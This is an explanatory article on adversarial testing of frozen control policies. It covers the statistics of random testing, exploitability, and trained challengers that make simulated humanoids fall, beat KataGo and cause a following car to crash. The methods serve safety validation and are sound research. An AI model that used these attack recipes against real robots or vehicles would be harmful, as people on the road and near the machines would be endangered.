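# Adversarial self-play for finding rare failures in trained control policies

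## Why random testing misses rare failures

A control policy is the rule a machine uses to turn sensor measurements into motor commands. In a walking robot, the policy takes in joint angles, tilt and speed many times a second, and outputs a force or target position for each joint. In a driverless car, it takes in the road layout and the movement of nearby traffic, and outputs steering, throttle and braking. Engineers still write these rules by hand for many machines. For machines that have many joints or operate in crowded surroundings, they now often use a neural network, which is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, or weights, that a training procedure sets.

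A trained control policy can pass thousands of tests and then fail badly in a situation that none of them contained. This happens partly because of how policies learn and partly because random sampling is likely to miss rare situations.

### Training in a simulator

Reinforcement learning trains a policy by trial and error. The trials usually run in a simulator, a program that computes how the machine and its surroundings move from one instant to the next. A simulated robot can fall a million times without breaking, and thousands of copies can run at once. However, simulated physics never quite matches the real machine, a difference engineers call the reality gap.

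Training consists of episodes, each a single run of the policy from a starting state to an end state or a time limit. At each step, the policy receives an observation and produces an action, the simulator computes the next state, and a formula the designers wrote gives the step a score, called the reward. After a batch of episodes, the learning algorithm adjusts the weights slightly so that actions that tended to precede a high total reward become more likely. As this process repeats, the average total reward per episode rises.

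*Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues at DeepMind, 2018) uses two simulations. In one, a humanoid body with 21 degrees of freedom starts each episode in a random standing pose and earns reward for staying on its feet. In the other, a car starts on a randomly generated track and earns reward for moving forward without crashing. Testers must also define a failure event in advance, which is the outcome they consider unacceptable. For the humanoid, it is the head dropping below a fixed height, and for the car, it is any collision with a wall. In aviation, one such event is a near mid-air collision, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically at the same moment.

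Some tasks, such as board games and robot football, include an opponent. A policy trained against a fixed opponent learns to exploit that opponent's habits and then stops improving. In self-play, agents (an agent is anything that acts according to a policy) train against copies or past versions of themselves, or against each other, so the opposition gets harder as they improve. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess and Go this way, without human games to copy.

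### Validation, then freezing

*A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) says that testers deem a system safe if they have searched the possible conditions adequately and found no failure, or if they have estimated the probability of failure and it is below an acceptable threshold. Much of this testing takes place in simulation, because real-world tests of an unfinished car or aircraft can be too dangerous.

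A mathematical proof of safety would be better than testing. Formal verification can supply such proofs, but it needs a mathematical model of the system and has to account for everything the system might do. Researchers have used it to prove properties of small neural networks, but Corso and colleagues note that networks with millions of weights are generally too large for it. Testers therefore treat the policy as a black box, running it and observing what happens.

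Once a policy has passed its tests, its makers normally freeze it, meaning they stop training and install fixed weights. If the policy kept learning in service, each update would change it, and the old test results would no longer apply. Because the same weights serve every situation, an update that improves braking in the rain may spoil a left turn that had passed every test. Learning also requires exploration, which means trying actions with uncertain results, and few operators want that around the public. However, freezing also means that every copy of the policy has the same faults until the makers release a new version.

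### How many clean episodes are enough

In random testing, testers draw starting conditions from the range they expect in service, run the frozen policy and count the failures. If the policy fails in any one episode with probability *e*, and the episodes are independent, the chance of *n* episodes in a row without a failure is (1 − *e*)^*n*.

Suppose the testers want 95% confidence that the failure probability is below *e*. They need a run so long that a policy with a failure probability of *e* would get through it at most one time in twenty:

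(1 − *e*)^*n* ≤ 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *e*). The numerator is about −3, and for small *e* the denominator is about −*e*, so the testers need about 3/*e* clean episodes.

Showing with 95% confidence that a policy fails less than once in 1,000 episodes takes 2,995 random episodes without a failure. A simulator can run that many easily, but it is about three times as many as one might expect. A run of 1,000 episodes without a failure is weak evidence, because a policy that fails once in 1,000 episodes on average has a 37% chance of producing one. If the test allows a single failure, it needs about 4,740 episodes to support the same conclusion.

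Random testing takes a very long time to show that a severe failure is rare enough to accept. Uesato and colleagues imagine a car company for which one at-fault accident outweighs the benefit of 100 million miles of faultless driving. The company must therefore show that its car causes fewer than one accident per 100 million miles. If *e* is that maximum acceptable rate per mile, the paper puts the minimum amount of testing at 1/*e*, or 100 million miles. Showing it with 95% confidence takes 3/*e*, or 300 million miles without an at-fault accident. One car driving day and night at 30 miles an hour would need about 1,140 years to cover that distance.

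Measuring a failure rate takes more episodes than showing that it lies below some limit. The relative standard error of the estimate is about 1/√*n* after *n* failures, so getting it down to 10% takes about 100 failures, or about 100/*e* episodes. That is 100,000 episodes in the first example and 10 billion miles in the second. Simulation reduces the resources needed for each episode, but random testing can still require a lot of them. Uesato and colleagues trained a humanoid that fell about once in 110,000 episodes, and found that reliably finding even one failure by random testing can take more resources than training did.

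A failure can be this rare even when each of its causes is ordinary. Suppose a robot falls only when the floor is slippery, its load has shifted and someone bumps it from the left. If each condition holds independently in one episode out of a hundred, random testing will produce all three together about once in a million episodes. Failures in a moving system also depend on the order and timing of events, and Corso and colleagues point out that the number of possible sequences is combinatorially large. The policy does not fail in nearly all of the sequences that random testing produces.

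Average scores do not help much in detecting rare failures. Suppose a policy earns 100 points for a clean episode and none for a fall. Its average is 99.9 if it falls once in 1,000 episodes and 99.99 if it falls once in 10,000. The second policy falls one-tenth as often, but the averages differ by only 0.09 points. In a test of 1,000 episodes, the first policy's average has a standard error of about 0.1, so the test cannot reliably distinguish the two. Training has the same problem, since a fall that occurs once in 100,000 episodes barely changes the average reward and gives the learning algorithm almost no examples of falling.

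### A low crash rate and a closed freeway lane

Driverless taxis, for example, perform well on average but have a recurring failure. Their software is much larger than a single network from a research simulation, but the arithmetic of sampling applies to any controller.

Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, had logged 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. By its own figures, its cars had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, regardless of fault, 82% fewer than the human benchmark of 3.77. That is roughly 180 crashes, where the benchmark predicts about 1,020. *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*, an outside study of an earlier period by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which US insurers fund, estimated that Waymo's cars had 64 crashes serious enough for a police report in about 50 million driverless miles. In *Waymo robotaxis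 crashed 68% less often than human drivers*, Jacobs puts the rates at 1.28 per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, but cautions that Waymo's crashes happened far more often on slow streets, where injuries tend to be milder.

Over the same spring, Waymo's cars repeatedly drove into freeway construction zones. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which Waymo filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the US vehicle safety regulator, describes the events. In Phoenix, one car on April 11 and five on April 19 drove past ramp closure signs into planned roadworks. In the San Francisco Bay Area on May 18, seven cars passed between the cones marking a closed lane and entered lanes with active construction. Waymo attributed the events to software that sometimes failed to recognise the construction zone and sometimes gave too much priority to avoiding other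 freeway hazards. The company recalled 3,871 vehicles, and by June 29 every car capable of driverless operation had new software meant to correct both faults.

The cars began entering closed lanes again in the autumn. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports eight closed-lane incidents between October 1 and November 6 and three more on November 9, none of which caused a collision or an injury. California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred the cars from the state's freeways on November 11, and Waymo then suspended driverless freeway rides everywhere. It also issued a second recall, covering 4,488 vehicles. As of November 30, the company's only finished remedy was keeping the cars off freeways.

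The crash figures are compatible with the closed-lane incidents because a car that enters a closed lane without hitting anyone doesn't add to the count of injury crashes, however much it endangers the road crew. Waymo's human benchmark also excludes freeways. A tester would have recorded eleven failures in the autumn incidents if failure meant entering a closed lane, but none if it meant an injury crash. The recall report omits the closures that other cars handled correctly, so it can't be used to calculate a failure rate per closure.

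The 3/*e* rule also assumes that episodes are independent, and these incidents suggest that they are not. Five of the failures happened on one day in April and seven on one day in May. Cars with identical software are likely to make the same mistake when they meet the same arrangement of cones. For the same reason, a hundred cars passing the same well-marked closure safely is much closer to one test than to a hundred.

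The rule also assumes that the policy doesn't change during the count. In *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026), Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, points out that Waymo's software and vehicles keep changing, so the system on the road today may differ from the one that drove many of the recorded miles. Even a perfect record over all 271.3 million miles would have fallen just short of the 300 million that the imaginary car company needs, and those miles span many versions of the software. Strictly, the count restarts at zero with each new version. A developer can carry over some confidence from the previous version, but only by arguing that the update didn't change the rest of the car's behaviour.

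Adversarial testing uses a second agent, the challenger, instead of chance to choose the pushes, sensor errors or movements of other vehicles that the frozen policy must handle. The challenger receives a reward when the policy fails, so training steers it towards situations that random testing would almost never produce.

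## The game against a frozen policy

A challenger and the policy it tests are two players in what mathematicians call a Markov game. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and on what the players do now. The game has four parts:

- a set of states, each recording where everything in the simulation is and how it is moving;
- two sets of actions, one for the frozen policy under test (the target policy) and one for the challenger;
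- a transition rule, *P*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*, *c*), which gives the probability of moving from state *s* to state *s*′ when the target takes action *a* and the challenger takes action *c*;
- two rewards at each step, one for each player.

For a walking robot, *a* might be a set of joint forces and *c* might be a push. In a zero-sum game the two rewards add up to zero, so the target loses whatever the challenger gains.

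When both players learn, each faces a problem that keeps changing. A push that topples the robot early in training may not topple it later, because the robot has learned to brace. *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes this instability as a major difficulty in training several agents at once. Freezing the robot's policy removes the instability for the challenger.

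### Turning two players into one

Suppose the robot is leaning left and the challenger pushes it further left. The target policy takes a step with probability 0.9 and stands still with probability 0.1. The robot falls 1% of the time if it steps and 50% of the time if it stands still. The push therefore causes a fall with probability 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.059. This probability stays the same as long as the target policy doesn't change, so the challenger can learn it by trial and error, just as it would learn how slippery a floor is.

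The general case works the same way. The target chooses action *a* in state *s* with a fixed probability π(*a* | *s*). Averaging over its possible actions gives a new transition rule that contains only the challenger's action:

*P*π(*s*′ | *s*, *c*) = Σ π(*a* | *s*) × *P*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*, *c*), summed over every action *a*

The same averaging turns the challenger's reward into a function *R*π(*s*, *c*). The game now has one set of states, one set of actions, one transition rule and one reward, which makes it a Markov decision process, the one-player problem that ordinary reinforcement learning algorithms solve. The algorithm doesn't need to compute the sum, because each time the simulator runs, the target picks an action in its usual way and the outcome is a random draw from the new transition rule.

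Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) used this reduction in *Adversarial Policies* to train challengers against simulated humanoids. They point out that the new transition rule is unknown even when the physics is known exactly, because it also depends on how the target behaves. The challenger therefore has to learn from experience. The reduction also works with more than two players if all but one are fixed. *Human-Level Performance in No-Press Diplomacy via Equilibrium Search* (2020) applies it to a seven-player board game, in which a single learner plays against six frozen policies.

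The state must contain everything the target's behaviour depends on, including the contents of its network's memory if it has one. A challenger that cannot see this memory still has a one-player problem, but a harder one, because it must act on partial information.

The challenger looks for a policy ν, a rule for choosing *c* in each state, that makes its expected total reward as large as possible:

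*J*(ν) = E[ Σ γ^*t* × *R*π(*s*, *c* at step *t*) ]

E means the average over many episodes, and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1 that gives later rewards less weight. Suppose the challenger receives 1 when the failure event occurs and 0 at every other step, each episode ends at the first failure, and γ is 1. *J*(ν) is then the probability that the target fails against this challenger. This probability can be close to 1 even for a policy that rarely fails in service, because the challenger produces its chosen situations far more often than they normally arise.

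*Optimal Attack and Defense for Reinforcement Learning* (McMahan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) proves that the reduction covers any mixture of interference with the state and the target's observations, actions and rewards. It also shows that, when the number of states is finite, a computer can find the best attack on a fixed policy in polynomial time, but finding the best defence is NP-hard in general if the attacker can alter observations, which means that no efficient method is known. The guarantee for attacks is of little use against a simulated robot, which has too many states to list. Testers instead train a neural network as the challenger, and it may not come close to the best attack.

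### What the challenger can see

White-box access lets testers read the target's weights and internal activity, while black-box access, which Gleave and colleagues had, does not. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) used an intermediate form, gray-box access, against the Go program KataGo. Their challenger could submit any board position to KataGo's network and read the output, but it could not access the weights. Corso and colleagues use "black box" more broadly, to include systems whose design is known but too complex to reason about.

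White-box access can greatly reduce the training that the search needs. In *Red Teaming with Mind Reading*, Casper, Killian and colleagues (2022) trained challengers against 20 target policies in a simulated football game. Challengers given access to the activity inside the target's network did as well after 5 million training steps as black-box challengers did after 50 million. Even with this access, the problem still has only one player, because a frozen network always responds to the same inputs in the same way. Casper and colleagues note that developers usually have this access and outside attackers usually don't, which gives developers an advantage when they try to fix the policy.

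### What a win or a loss proves

Rock-paper-scissors is small enough to work out in full. Suppose a frozen player chooses rock 50% of the time, paper 30% and scissors 20%. A win is worth 1, a loss −1 and a tie 0.

| Challenger always plays | Wins | Loses | Average gain per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paper | 50% | 20% | +0.3 |
| Rock | 20% | 30% | −0.1 |
| Scissors | 30% | 50% | −0.2 |

Paper is the best response, meaning the strategy that earns the most against this opponent. Suppose a challenger tries rock and scissors early in training but never tries paper. It settles on rock, the better of the two, and loses 0.1 per round. A tester who saw only that result would report no weakness, although the frozen player is still just as easy to beat.

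A player who chose each move a third of the time would have no such weakness. Two players who both do this are in a Nash equilibrium, in which neither can gain by changing strategy alone. Each earns 0 on average, and this figure is the value of the game. Exploitability measures how far below that value a policy falls against its worst possible opponent. Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020), in *Approximate Exploitability*, define it for one player as

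δ(π) = *v*\* − min *v*(π, ν), taken over every possible challenger ν

where *v*\* is the value of the game and *v*(π, ν) is what the target earns against challenger ν. For the frozen player, δ is 0 − (−0.3) = 0.3.

Any challenger does at most as well as the best one, so its result gives a lower bound on the exploitability δ. The paper player's result shows that exploitability is at least 0.3. The rock player's result shows only that it is at least −0.1, which is uninformative because exploitability cannot be negative. A failed search is informative if the testers know that their challenger is within some margin ε of the best response, because exploitability is then at most the challenger's gain plus ε. In rock-paper-scissors they can find ε by checking all three moves, but they have no such margin for a neural network trained against a robot.

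The gain is an average, so testers must measure it over enough fresh rounds to rule out luck. Over 100 rounds, the paper player's average has a standard error of about 0.08. If testers train many challengers and keep the best, they should measure its gain again in new rounds, because the highest of several noisy scores tends to be too high.

In practice, a weak search can miss serious weaknesses and make a policy look safe. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary*, tested a simulated four-legged robot whose policy had already been trained to resist small sensor errors. The robot earned an average reward of 4,292 per episode without sensor errors and 4,986 with random ones. Its average also stayed above 4,292 under two more elaborate attacks. A challenger trained by reinforcement learning, with errors limited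 to the same size, reduced the average to 2,511.

Learned challengers fail too. Timbers and colleagues trained one against successive versions of a chess agent built like AlphaZero. It beat the version saved after 50,000 training updates, but none from 100,000 updates onwards. They suspect the challenger never won against the later versions and so had no wins to learn from. The agent was still beatable, since it could not win against Stockfish, a standard chess program, at any setting above level 5.

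Testers can roughly gauge a search method's strength by trying it on policies whose exploitability they already know. In a simplified form of no-limit poker, Timbers and colleagues' learned challenger found 98.9% of the exploitability of a player that acts at random, but only 69% for one that calls every bet. An older method built on hand-written poker rules found 64.6% and 99.1%, respectively. Neither method did better on both players, so a good result on one target does not show how close the same method will come on another. *Mean-Field Diffuser* (2026) deals with this by training three challengers with different methods and keeping the highest gain, which it still describes as a lower bound.

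A strong general player doesn't necessarily make a good challenger either. Someone who plays rock, paper and scissors equally often breaks even on average, whatever the frozen player does. Timbers and colleagues saw the same effect in a small poker game, where a near-equilibrium player won only 30% of what a best response could have won from a weak opponent.

In a symmetric game such as rock-paper-scissors, the value is 0 because the players have the same options, but nobody knows how well the best possible policy would do for a robot that someone is pushing. Pinto, Davidson and colleagues (2017) point out in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* that an unreasonably strong adversary can always prevent the robot from doing its task. If the challenger can push hard enough to knock the robot over under any policy, the target falls in every episode, yet its exploitability is zero because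 no policy would do better. A fall proves that the target can fail under the disturbances the challenger used. Showing that the target could have done better requires more evidence, such as another policy that stays upright. Strictly, that policy must withstand every push the challenger could make, because a policy that survives one push may fall at another.

Driving raises the same problem because it depends on cooperation. Gleave and colleagues note that even an optimal policy may be exploitable in such settings, which is why they studied zero-sum games.

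### Why self-play leaves weaknesses

Gleave et al. and Wang et al. both targeted policies that had learned by self-play. Their challengers beat these policies, even though the policies had spent their whole training facing opponents that were trying to beat them.

One reason is that "beats" is not always transitive. Suppose an agent that always plays rock trains against itself. It learns to play paper, then scissors to beat paper, then rock again. Each version beats the one before, yet the agent ends up where it started. A copy frozen at any point would lose every round to one of the three moves. Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues (2019) explain in *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* that self-play assumes an agent that beats its latest version will also beat the earlier ones. Few games are purely transitive, where a single rating decides who wins, or purely cyclic, like rock-paper-scissors.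 The paper proves that each game in a broad class of two-player games can be split into a transitive part and a cyclic part.

According to *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, self-play provably reaches an equilibrium in zero-sum games of perfect information, but in other games it can cycle and produce policies that are easy to exploit. Perfect information requires the players to take turns and see everything that has happened, so the proof doesn't cover two robots that move at the same moment.

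The proof covers Go, but only for an idealised form of self-play, and KataGo is a neural network with finite training. Wang and colleagues' challengers won more than 97% of their games against KataGo at superhuman settings, although human amateurs can beat these challengers. The result also counts against a reassuring argument in *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (2020), which Wang and colleagues take to imply that games such as Go become more transitive as the players get stronger.

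Self-play can also stop at a local equilibrium. Training changes a network's weights in small steps, so it can reach a point where no small change helps either player, even though a very different strategy would win easily. A challenger that starts from random weights may find that strategy because it starts somewhere else, which is why Gleave and colleagues expect their method to work against such policies.

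Some situations also stop appearing in training as the players improve. Timbers and colleagues trained their own version of AlphaZero on Go, and their challenger learned to reach almost full boards where the agent estimated a high chance of winning. The agent then passed, which ended the game in a loss. Their best guess is that the agent had met such boards only at the very start of self-play and had forgotten how they ended. The failure depends on computer scoring rules. Human players would have removed the dead stones and given AlphaZero the win.

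Training against an opponent appears to make a policy harder to exploit. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports an experiment in which researchers froze several policies and trained a challenger against each until the challenger stopped improving. The policy that had trained alone was easier to exploit than almost all the policies that had trained against another player.

### How the method differs from related ones

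Developers use ordinary self-play to produce a stronger player. Testers freeze a player and train a challenger against it to find the player's failures. *Beyond Reasoning* (2025) describes both for Solly, an agent that plays the bluffing game Liar's Poker. Solly trained against its own changing policy. The researchers then froze one version and trained a new opponent against it to measure how exploitable it was. A compact network was enough for the opponent because the policy it faced didn't change.

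Robust adversarial training, which developers use to make policies sturdier, lets both sides learn. Pinto and colleagues alternate between training the robot's policy against a fixed adversary and training the adversary against a fixed policy. The second half of each cycle is the frozen game, but the goal is different. Robust training looks for the policy with the best worst case, max over π of min over ν of *v*(π, ν), while a tester wants only the inner minimum for one given π. Training both sides can also become unstable. *Taming the Adversary* (2026) notes that the adversary may learn faster than the policy and produce overly aggressive disturbances. The two methods can be used in sequence. *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Robust Planetary Landing* (2026) first trains an adversary against a frozen landing controller, then lets both learn in turn. Although the controller had already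 practised with random disturbances, an adversary working within the same limits still made its landings less precise.

Researchers have also attacked policies by adding tiny errors to their inputs, as others had done with image classifiers. Many of these attacks use the network's gradients, which show how its output responds to small changes in its input, to pick a harmful error at each moment. Gleave and colleagues object that a pedestrian or another driver can change a car's camera image only by moving, not by editing its pixels, so their challengers act in the same world as the target. But the mathematics also allows a challenger that alters the target's inputs directly. Zhang and colleagues trained one by solving a one-player problem in which the challenger's action is the sensor error. Because this challenger learns from whole episodes, it can choose an error that does little harm now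 but leads to a fall later.

In engineering, falsification means searching for any example that breaks a safety requirement. Training a challenger is one way to do this, and an older way is to use a general-purpose optimiser, which treats the sequence of disturbances as a single list of numbers. For a ten-second episode with 20 pushes per second and three numbers per push, the list has 600 entries. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, observe that this approach makes no use of the order of events. A challenger that learns from each step can discover that a certain stumble is dangerous and then look for ways to cause it. It also learns a rule that reacts to what the target does, whereas the optimiser returns one fixed sequence, which may not work again if the target or the simulator behaves randomly. Lee and colleagues' method also uses reinforcement learning,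 but searches for the most likely failure.

Formal verification can prove that no failure exists, which a challenger can never do, but Lee and colleagues note that engineers often have to simplify their model of the system or check only part of it. An automated theorem prover may also fail to find a proof, which does not show that the system is unsafe.

This search has several names. Game theorists call it computing a best response, and the learner that does it is sometimes called an "exploiter". Gleave and colleagues call the trained challenger an adversarial policy, and Wang and colleagues call the training "victim-play" to distinguish it from self-play. "Adversarial self-play" is a loose name when only one side learns, because the challenger is not playing a copy or past version of itself. *Beyond Games* (2023), a review of systems that combine neural networks with tree search, found that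 many authors use "self-play" in different senses and that the field has no accepted definition.

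## Challengers that act as another player

A challenger can play an opponent, a pedestrian or another driver. It controls one body in the simulation, obeys the same physics as the target policy, and can affect the target only by touching it or being seen by it. Gleave and colleagues trained challengers of this kind that beat policies trained for far longer. In two games, the challengers won without ever standing up.

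### Four games between simulated robots

The experiments used four two-player games in MuJoCo, a physics simulator:

- In You Shall Not Pass, a humanoid runner and a humanoid blocker start face to face. The runner wins if it reaches the finish line, and otherwise the blocker wins.
- Kick and Defend is a penalty shoot-out between humanoids. The kicker wins if the ball goes between the posts, and otherwise the goalkeeper wins, provided it stays near the goal.
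- In Sumo Humans, two humanoids meet in a round arena, and a player wins if it is still standing after the other has fallen.
- Sumo Ants is the same contest between four-legged bodies.

Each player observes the positions, velocities and contact forces of its own joints and the positions of its opponent's joints. The eleven target policies came from an earlier project on self-play. They had trained in pairs, against randomly chosen old versions of their opponents, for 680 million to 1,360 million time steps.

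Gleave and colleagues froze these policies and trained each challenger for 20 million steps, less than 3% of the targets' training. The challenger received a reward only at the end of an episode, positive for a win and negative for a loss or a draw, with no separate reward for standing, running or blocking. Training one challenger took about eight hours on four processor cores.

In You Shall Not Pass, the challenger won 86% of episodes as the blocker, compared with 47% for the ordinary blocker trained by self-play. The challenger drops to the ground in a contorted position and never stands up, and the runner falls over although the two never touch. In Kick and Defend, the challenger also stays on the ground as the goalkeeper, and it beat most of the kickers more often than ordinary goalkeepers did.

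The sumo results were weaker. A sumo player that falls loses at once, so the challenger learned to kneel stably in the centre of the arena. One target fell over trying to tackle it in 88% of episodes. Against the other two targets, the challengers won 62% and 45% of episodes, less than ordinary opponents did. Some of these wins also depend on a rule change by Gleave and colleagues, who counted a fall before any contact as a loss instead of a draw. The challengers did poorly in Sumo Ants.

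The published win rates are from the best of five challengers trained from different random starting weights. Wu, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Policy Training against Deep Reinforcement Learning*, repeated the attack on the runner from eight starting points and got an average win rate of about 50%. Reporting the best result is legitimate because one successful challenger is enough to prove a weakness, but a tester who trains only one challenger may easily get a poor one.

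### Why the challengers win

In You Shall Not Pass and the sumo games, an opponent's strangeness alone doesn't make the target policies fail, even though they have met only competent opponents. Gleave and colleagues tested them against two opponents that had learned nothing, one that moved at random and one that exerted no force. Each won less than 1% of episodes in those games. In Kick and Defend, the untrained opponents won as many as 30% to 50%. A limp goalkeeper can hardly save a shot, so the kickers must often fail unaided, and some of the challengers' wins in that game may have the same cause. The test doesn't rule out that some strange positions would make the targets fail, because two untrained opponents take up very few of the strange positions that a body can reach.

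*Agile Interception of a Flying Target using Competitive Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes drones that sometimes crashed when their opponent hovered or flew erratically. The paper attributes this partly to training against only the latest version of each opponent.

A blocker might also win by getting in the runner's way. To test this, Gleave and colleagues replaced the runner's view of the blocker with fixed values typical of the start of an episode.

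| Blocker | Wins against the normal runner | Wins against the blinded runner |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 47% | 78% |
| Challenger | 86% | 1% |

Blinding the runner made it worse against the ordinary blocker but almost unbeatable against the challenger. The runner has to see the challenger to fall, so the challenger doesn't win by obstruction. The comparison also shows that the runner could have avoided the failure, since the same network in the same body reaches the line when it has less information.

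The blinding test doesn't show which part of the challenger's posture makes the runner lose. It also doesn't show that the blinded runner is safe, because this challenger had trained against a runner that could see. A challenger trained against the blinded runner might learn to win through physical contact. After Gleave and colleagues retrained the normal runner to withstand the first challenger, new challengers learned to trip it.

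Gleave and colleagues also suspected that a policy is easier to mislead when its opponent controls more of what it observes. A humanoid opponent's joint positions take 24 numbers to describe and an ant's take 15, and the challengers won much less often in Sumo Ants than in Sumo Humans. This fits the idea, but it compares only two bodies, and the four-legged ant is presumably also harder to topple. Bui, Mai and Nguyen (2022) add in *Imitating Opponent to Win* that a Sumo Ants target can often get a draw by jumping to the ground without touching its opponent. This keeps the challenger's win rate low whatever other weaknesses the target has.

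An opponent doesn't need many joints to mislead a policy. In a much simpler experiment, *Observed Adversaries in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Lim and Soh, 2022) trained a robot to carry two boxes to a cart while a simulated human walked on the far side of a road that neither could cross. The robot knew the exact position of everything, and the human's position didn't affect its task. Five robots were trained alongside a human who moved at random, and all five scored close to the maximum. Lim and Soh then trained simulated humans to act as challengers, which reduced a robot's average reward by as much as 126%, to below zero. Typically, the human loitered near the edge of the map, and the robot stopped on its way to the second box and stayed there until time ran out.

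Lim and Soh's next experiment points to gaps in training as the cause. The random human had chosen a new direction at every step, so it had stayed within a small part of its area. When the human instead kept to one direction for 5 to 15 steps at a time, it covered much more ground, and robots trained alongside it averaged at least 5.27 out of 6 against every challenger. Their networks still gave weight to the human's position, so they hadn't learned to ignore it. Lim and Soh hypothesize that the robots had seen the human in enough places to respond correctly. Training can cover a map with two coordinates, but a humanoid opponent can take far too many postures for the same remedy to work directly.

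Finally, Gleave and colleagues recorded a target network's internal activity over 20,000 time steps, fitted a statistical model to its activity against an ordinary opponent, and measured how likely its activity against other opponents was under that model. The challenger produced the least likely activity, so the network does not process it like any other opponent. But unusual activity can't fully explain the falls, because the random opponent produced activity almost as unusual and won almost nothing in You Shall Not Pass. In Sumo Humans, ordinary opponents that the model had not been fitted to also produced activity as unusual as the random opponent's. An alarm triggered by unusual activity would therefore also go off for opponents that the target handles well.

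### Learning how the target behaves

In the original attack, the challenger learns about the target only by playing against it and seeing who wins. Later methods give the challenger a model of the target, which makes the search faster or stronger.

Wu, Guo and colleagues train two extra networks while the challenger plays. One predicts the target's action from what it observes, and the other predicts what it will observe next. Together, they let the challenger estimate how changing its own movement would change the target's response. Training then favours movements that change the target's action a lot but its observations only a little. The weight on this goal varies from moment to moment with how strongly the target's action seems to depend on the challenger. In You Shall Not Pass, the method raised the average win rate from about 50% to about 60%, and it reached 50% after 11 million steps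 instead of 20 million. Replacing the estimates of dependence with random numbers lowered the win rate to about 40%, so those estimates contribute to the gain.

In *Adversarial Policy Learning in Two-player Competitive Games*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2021) changed the challenger's goal to maximising the difference between its own reward and the target's, because in many games one player's loss is not exactly the other's gain. Bui and colleagues kept this goal and added an imitator, a network that learns over successive episodes to copy the target and predicts the target's next move for the challenger. They compared the methods on the four MuJoCo games. The table gives the percentage of games each opponent won, with the percentage won or drawn in brackets.

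| Game | Ordinary opponent | Original attack | Changed goal | Changed goal and imitator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kick and Defend | 28 (29) | 48 (49) | 80 (80) | 89 (90) |
| You Shall Not Pass | 38 (38) | 56 (56) | 68 (68) | 67 (67) |
| Sumo Humans | 7 (7) | 22 (61) | 36 (77) | 72 (87) |
| Sumo Ants | 39 (56) | 10 (41) | 2 (81) | 3 (80) |

These figures differ from those that Gleave and colleagues reported for the same games, so only comparisons within the table are reliable. The imitator helped most in Sumo Humans, where the challenger has to stay upright and react. It made no difference in You Shall Not Pass. In Sumo Ants, the newer challengers almost never won but avoided defeat about 80% of the time, so they succeeded only if a draw counts as a failure of the target.

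Bui and colleagues then blinded the challengers. In You Shall Not Pass, the ordinary blocker's win rate fell from 38% to 1%, but the original challenger's fell only from 56% to 48%. A challenger lying on the ground evidently doesn't need to watch the runner much, since much the same posture works whatever the runner does. In Sumo Humans, the original challenger's win rate fell from 22% to zero, while the challenger with the imitator still won 66%, although the imitator's forecasts still gave it some information about the target.

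A developer can also read the target's network directly instead of imitating it. Casper and colleagues, whose football challengers needed a tenth of the usual training, tried three kinds of information from the network. The first was the probability that the target gave to each of its possible next actions, and the second was the target's estimate of its own future reward. In a zero-sum game, the challenger's expected reward is roughly the negative of that estimate, so the challenger doesn't have to learn to predict it from scratch. The third was the activity in the network's last layer, and the challengers that read it performed best. The targets had trained for only 50 million steps, the same as the challengers, so the experiment doesn't show how much training this would save against a policy trained for a billion steps.

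### A lead car that makes its follower crash

*Training Adversarial Agents to Exploit Weaknesses in Deep Control Policies* (Kuutti, Fallah and Bowden, 2020) applies the method to highway driving. The challenger drives the lead car, and the target is meant to follow two seconds behind it. The challenger's reward at each step is 1 divided by the gap in seconds, capped at 100, so it rises as the target gets closer. Episodes last five minutes or until a collision.

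The researchers kept the challenger within a set range of highway speeds and limited its braking to 6 metres per second squared and its acceleration to 2. They criticise an earlier experiment in which the challenger drove into the target from behind at high speed, because a good driver could hardly avoid such a crash and would not be to blame for it.

Two neural-network drivers, one trained by imitating examples of driving and the other by reinforcement learning, each faced five challengers in each of four speed ranges. Each challenger trained for 2,500 episodes. The imitation driver had 11,227 collisions and the reinforcement-learning driver had 16. At the speeds both had trained on, 17 to 30 metres per second, the imitation driver crashed in 19% of episodes and the reinforcement-learning driver never crashed. This suggests that a following driver can avoid these crashes, although the reinforcement-learning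 driver faced challengers trained against itself, not the exact manoeuvres that made the imitation driver crash.

In earlier tests, both drivers had completed ten hours of simulated driving behind a car that followed hand-designed manoeuvres, and neither had crashed. The imitation driver had looked safer, since its gap never fell below 1.7 seconds, while the other's fell to 1.1. The challengers revealed that whenever the gap exceeds two seconds, the imitation driver accelerates to close it, even if the car ahead is braking and the distance is shrinking fast. One challenger exploited this flaw by repeatedly speeding up and slowing down until the follower was accelerating hard towards it, and then braking. Another slowed both cars down, sped away so that the follower would accelerate after it, and braked as the follower caught up.

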